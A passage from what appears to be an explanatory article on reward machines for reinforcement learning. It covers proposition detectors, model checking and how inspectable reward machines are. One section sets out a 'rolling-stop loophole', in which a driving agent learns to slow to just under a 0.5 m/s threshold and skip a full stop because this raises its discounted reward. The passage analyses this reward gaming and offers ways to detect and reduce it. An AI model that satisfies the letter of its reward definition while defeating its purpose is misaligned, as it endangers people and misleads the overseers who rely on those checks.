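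*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), as Parac and Ardon describe it, needs more human work. People choose the propositions and label recorded episodes, from which the system learns its detector. It then treats every detection as correct, so its tracking would not flag a mistake. Parac and Ardon's system matched it in the grid game without human labels for training the detector. But their detector, trained on the model's labels, was almost perfect there, so this test gives little evidence of how either system handles errors.

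### The rolling-stop loophole

A car can also break the law when every label is correct by the designer's definition. Sensors rarely report exactly zero for a stationary car, so a designer might define "still" as any speed below 0.5 m/s, or about 1 mph. A car that slows to 0.49 m/s near the line then counts as having stopped. If it brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², it saves almost half a second compared with a full stop. Half a second is one step in the stop-sign example. With γ = 0.9, arriving one step sooner makes the +10 reward worth about 11% more, so the optimal policy is a rolling stop.

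None of the remedies above would help, because the machine is in the state that the designer's definition requires. A perfect tracker would assign 100% probability to "stopped".

A stricter definition makes the loophole smaller. If "stopped" requires a speed below 0.1 m/s for a full second, the car can move at most 10 cm in that time, and creeping saves it only about a tenth of a second. An engineer can also check whether the agent exploits the loophole by measuring the car's lowest speed at each stop sign with an independent instrument. If these speeds cluster just below the threshold, the agent has learned to meet the definition without fully stopping.

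### Is a reward machine easier to inspect?

A traffic lawyer could read the stop-sign machine's seven rows without knowing anything about machine learning. A model checker can also go through every possible sequence of labels and prove, for example, that no car reaches "arrived" without passing through "stopped". Using it to check whether a car that backs away from the line must stop again would reveal the loophole described earlier.

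The machine also helps after an accident because it leaves a record of its state changes, which an agent that stores the past in a neural network does not. If the log shows that the machine moved to "stopped" at frame 212, an engineer can look at that frame and check whether the car was standing still.

However, these checks concern labels, which may come from a neural network that nobody can interpret. A readable reward machine can therefore be misleading, as the robot-arm tasks show. The rule that the task is complete when the drawer and window are open is easy to understand, but the vision-language model was right about whether the window was fully open in only 59% of frames. The window was fully open in 36% of frames, so a detector that always answered "no" would have been right 64% of the time.

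Machines also soon become too large to read. Li and colleagues left the kitchen machine, which has only nine states, out of their paper because of its size, and the six-state machine for the coloured pillars because it has too many edges. A model checker can still handle such machines, but only for properties that somebody thinks to check. Once the agent is in use, Li and colleagues' most accurate method, TDM, estimates the machine state with a neural network instead of tracking it with the transition table. The table, which people can inspect, therefore no longer determines what the policy receives.

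Propositions still have an advantage over a single network that outputs the reward, because engineers can test each one separately. Parac and Ardon could report the 59% only because "window fully open" can be checked on its own. The model recognised an unlocked drawer 98% of the time, so an engineer would know to replace the window detector. If the labelling function is a simple formula, people can also find errors by reading it. For example, they can see that "speed below 0.5 m/s" would count a rolling stop as a stop.

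The claim that reward machines are easier to inspect holds for the transition table, as long as the table is small and the car actually uses it. A neural detector can only be tested. The tests should cover whole approaches to a junction, because a detector that is 99.9% accurate per frame can still cause a false stop in one approach out of 25.
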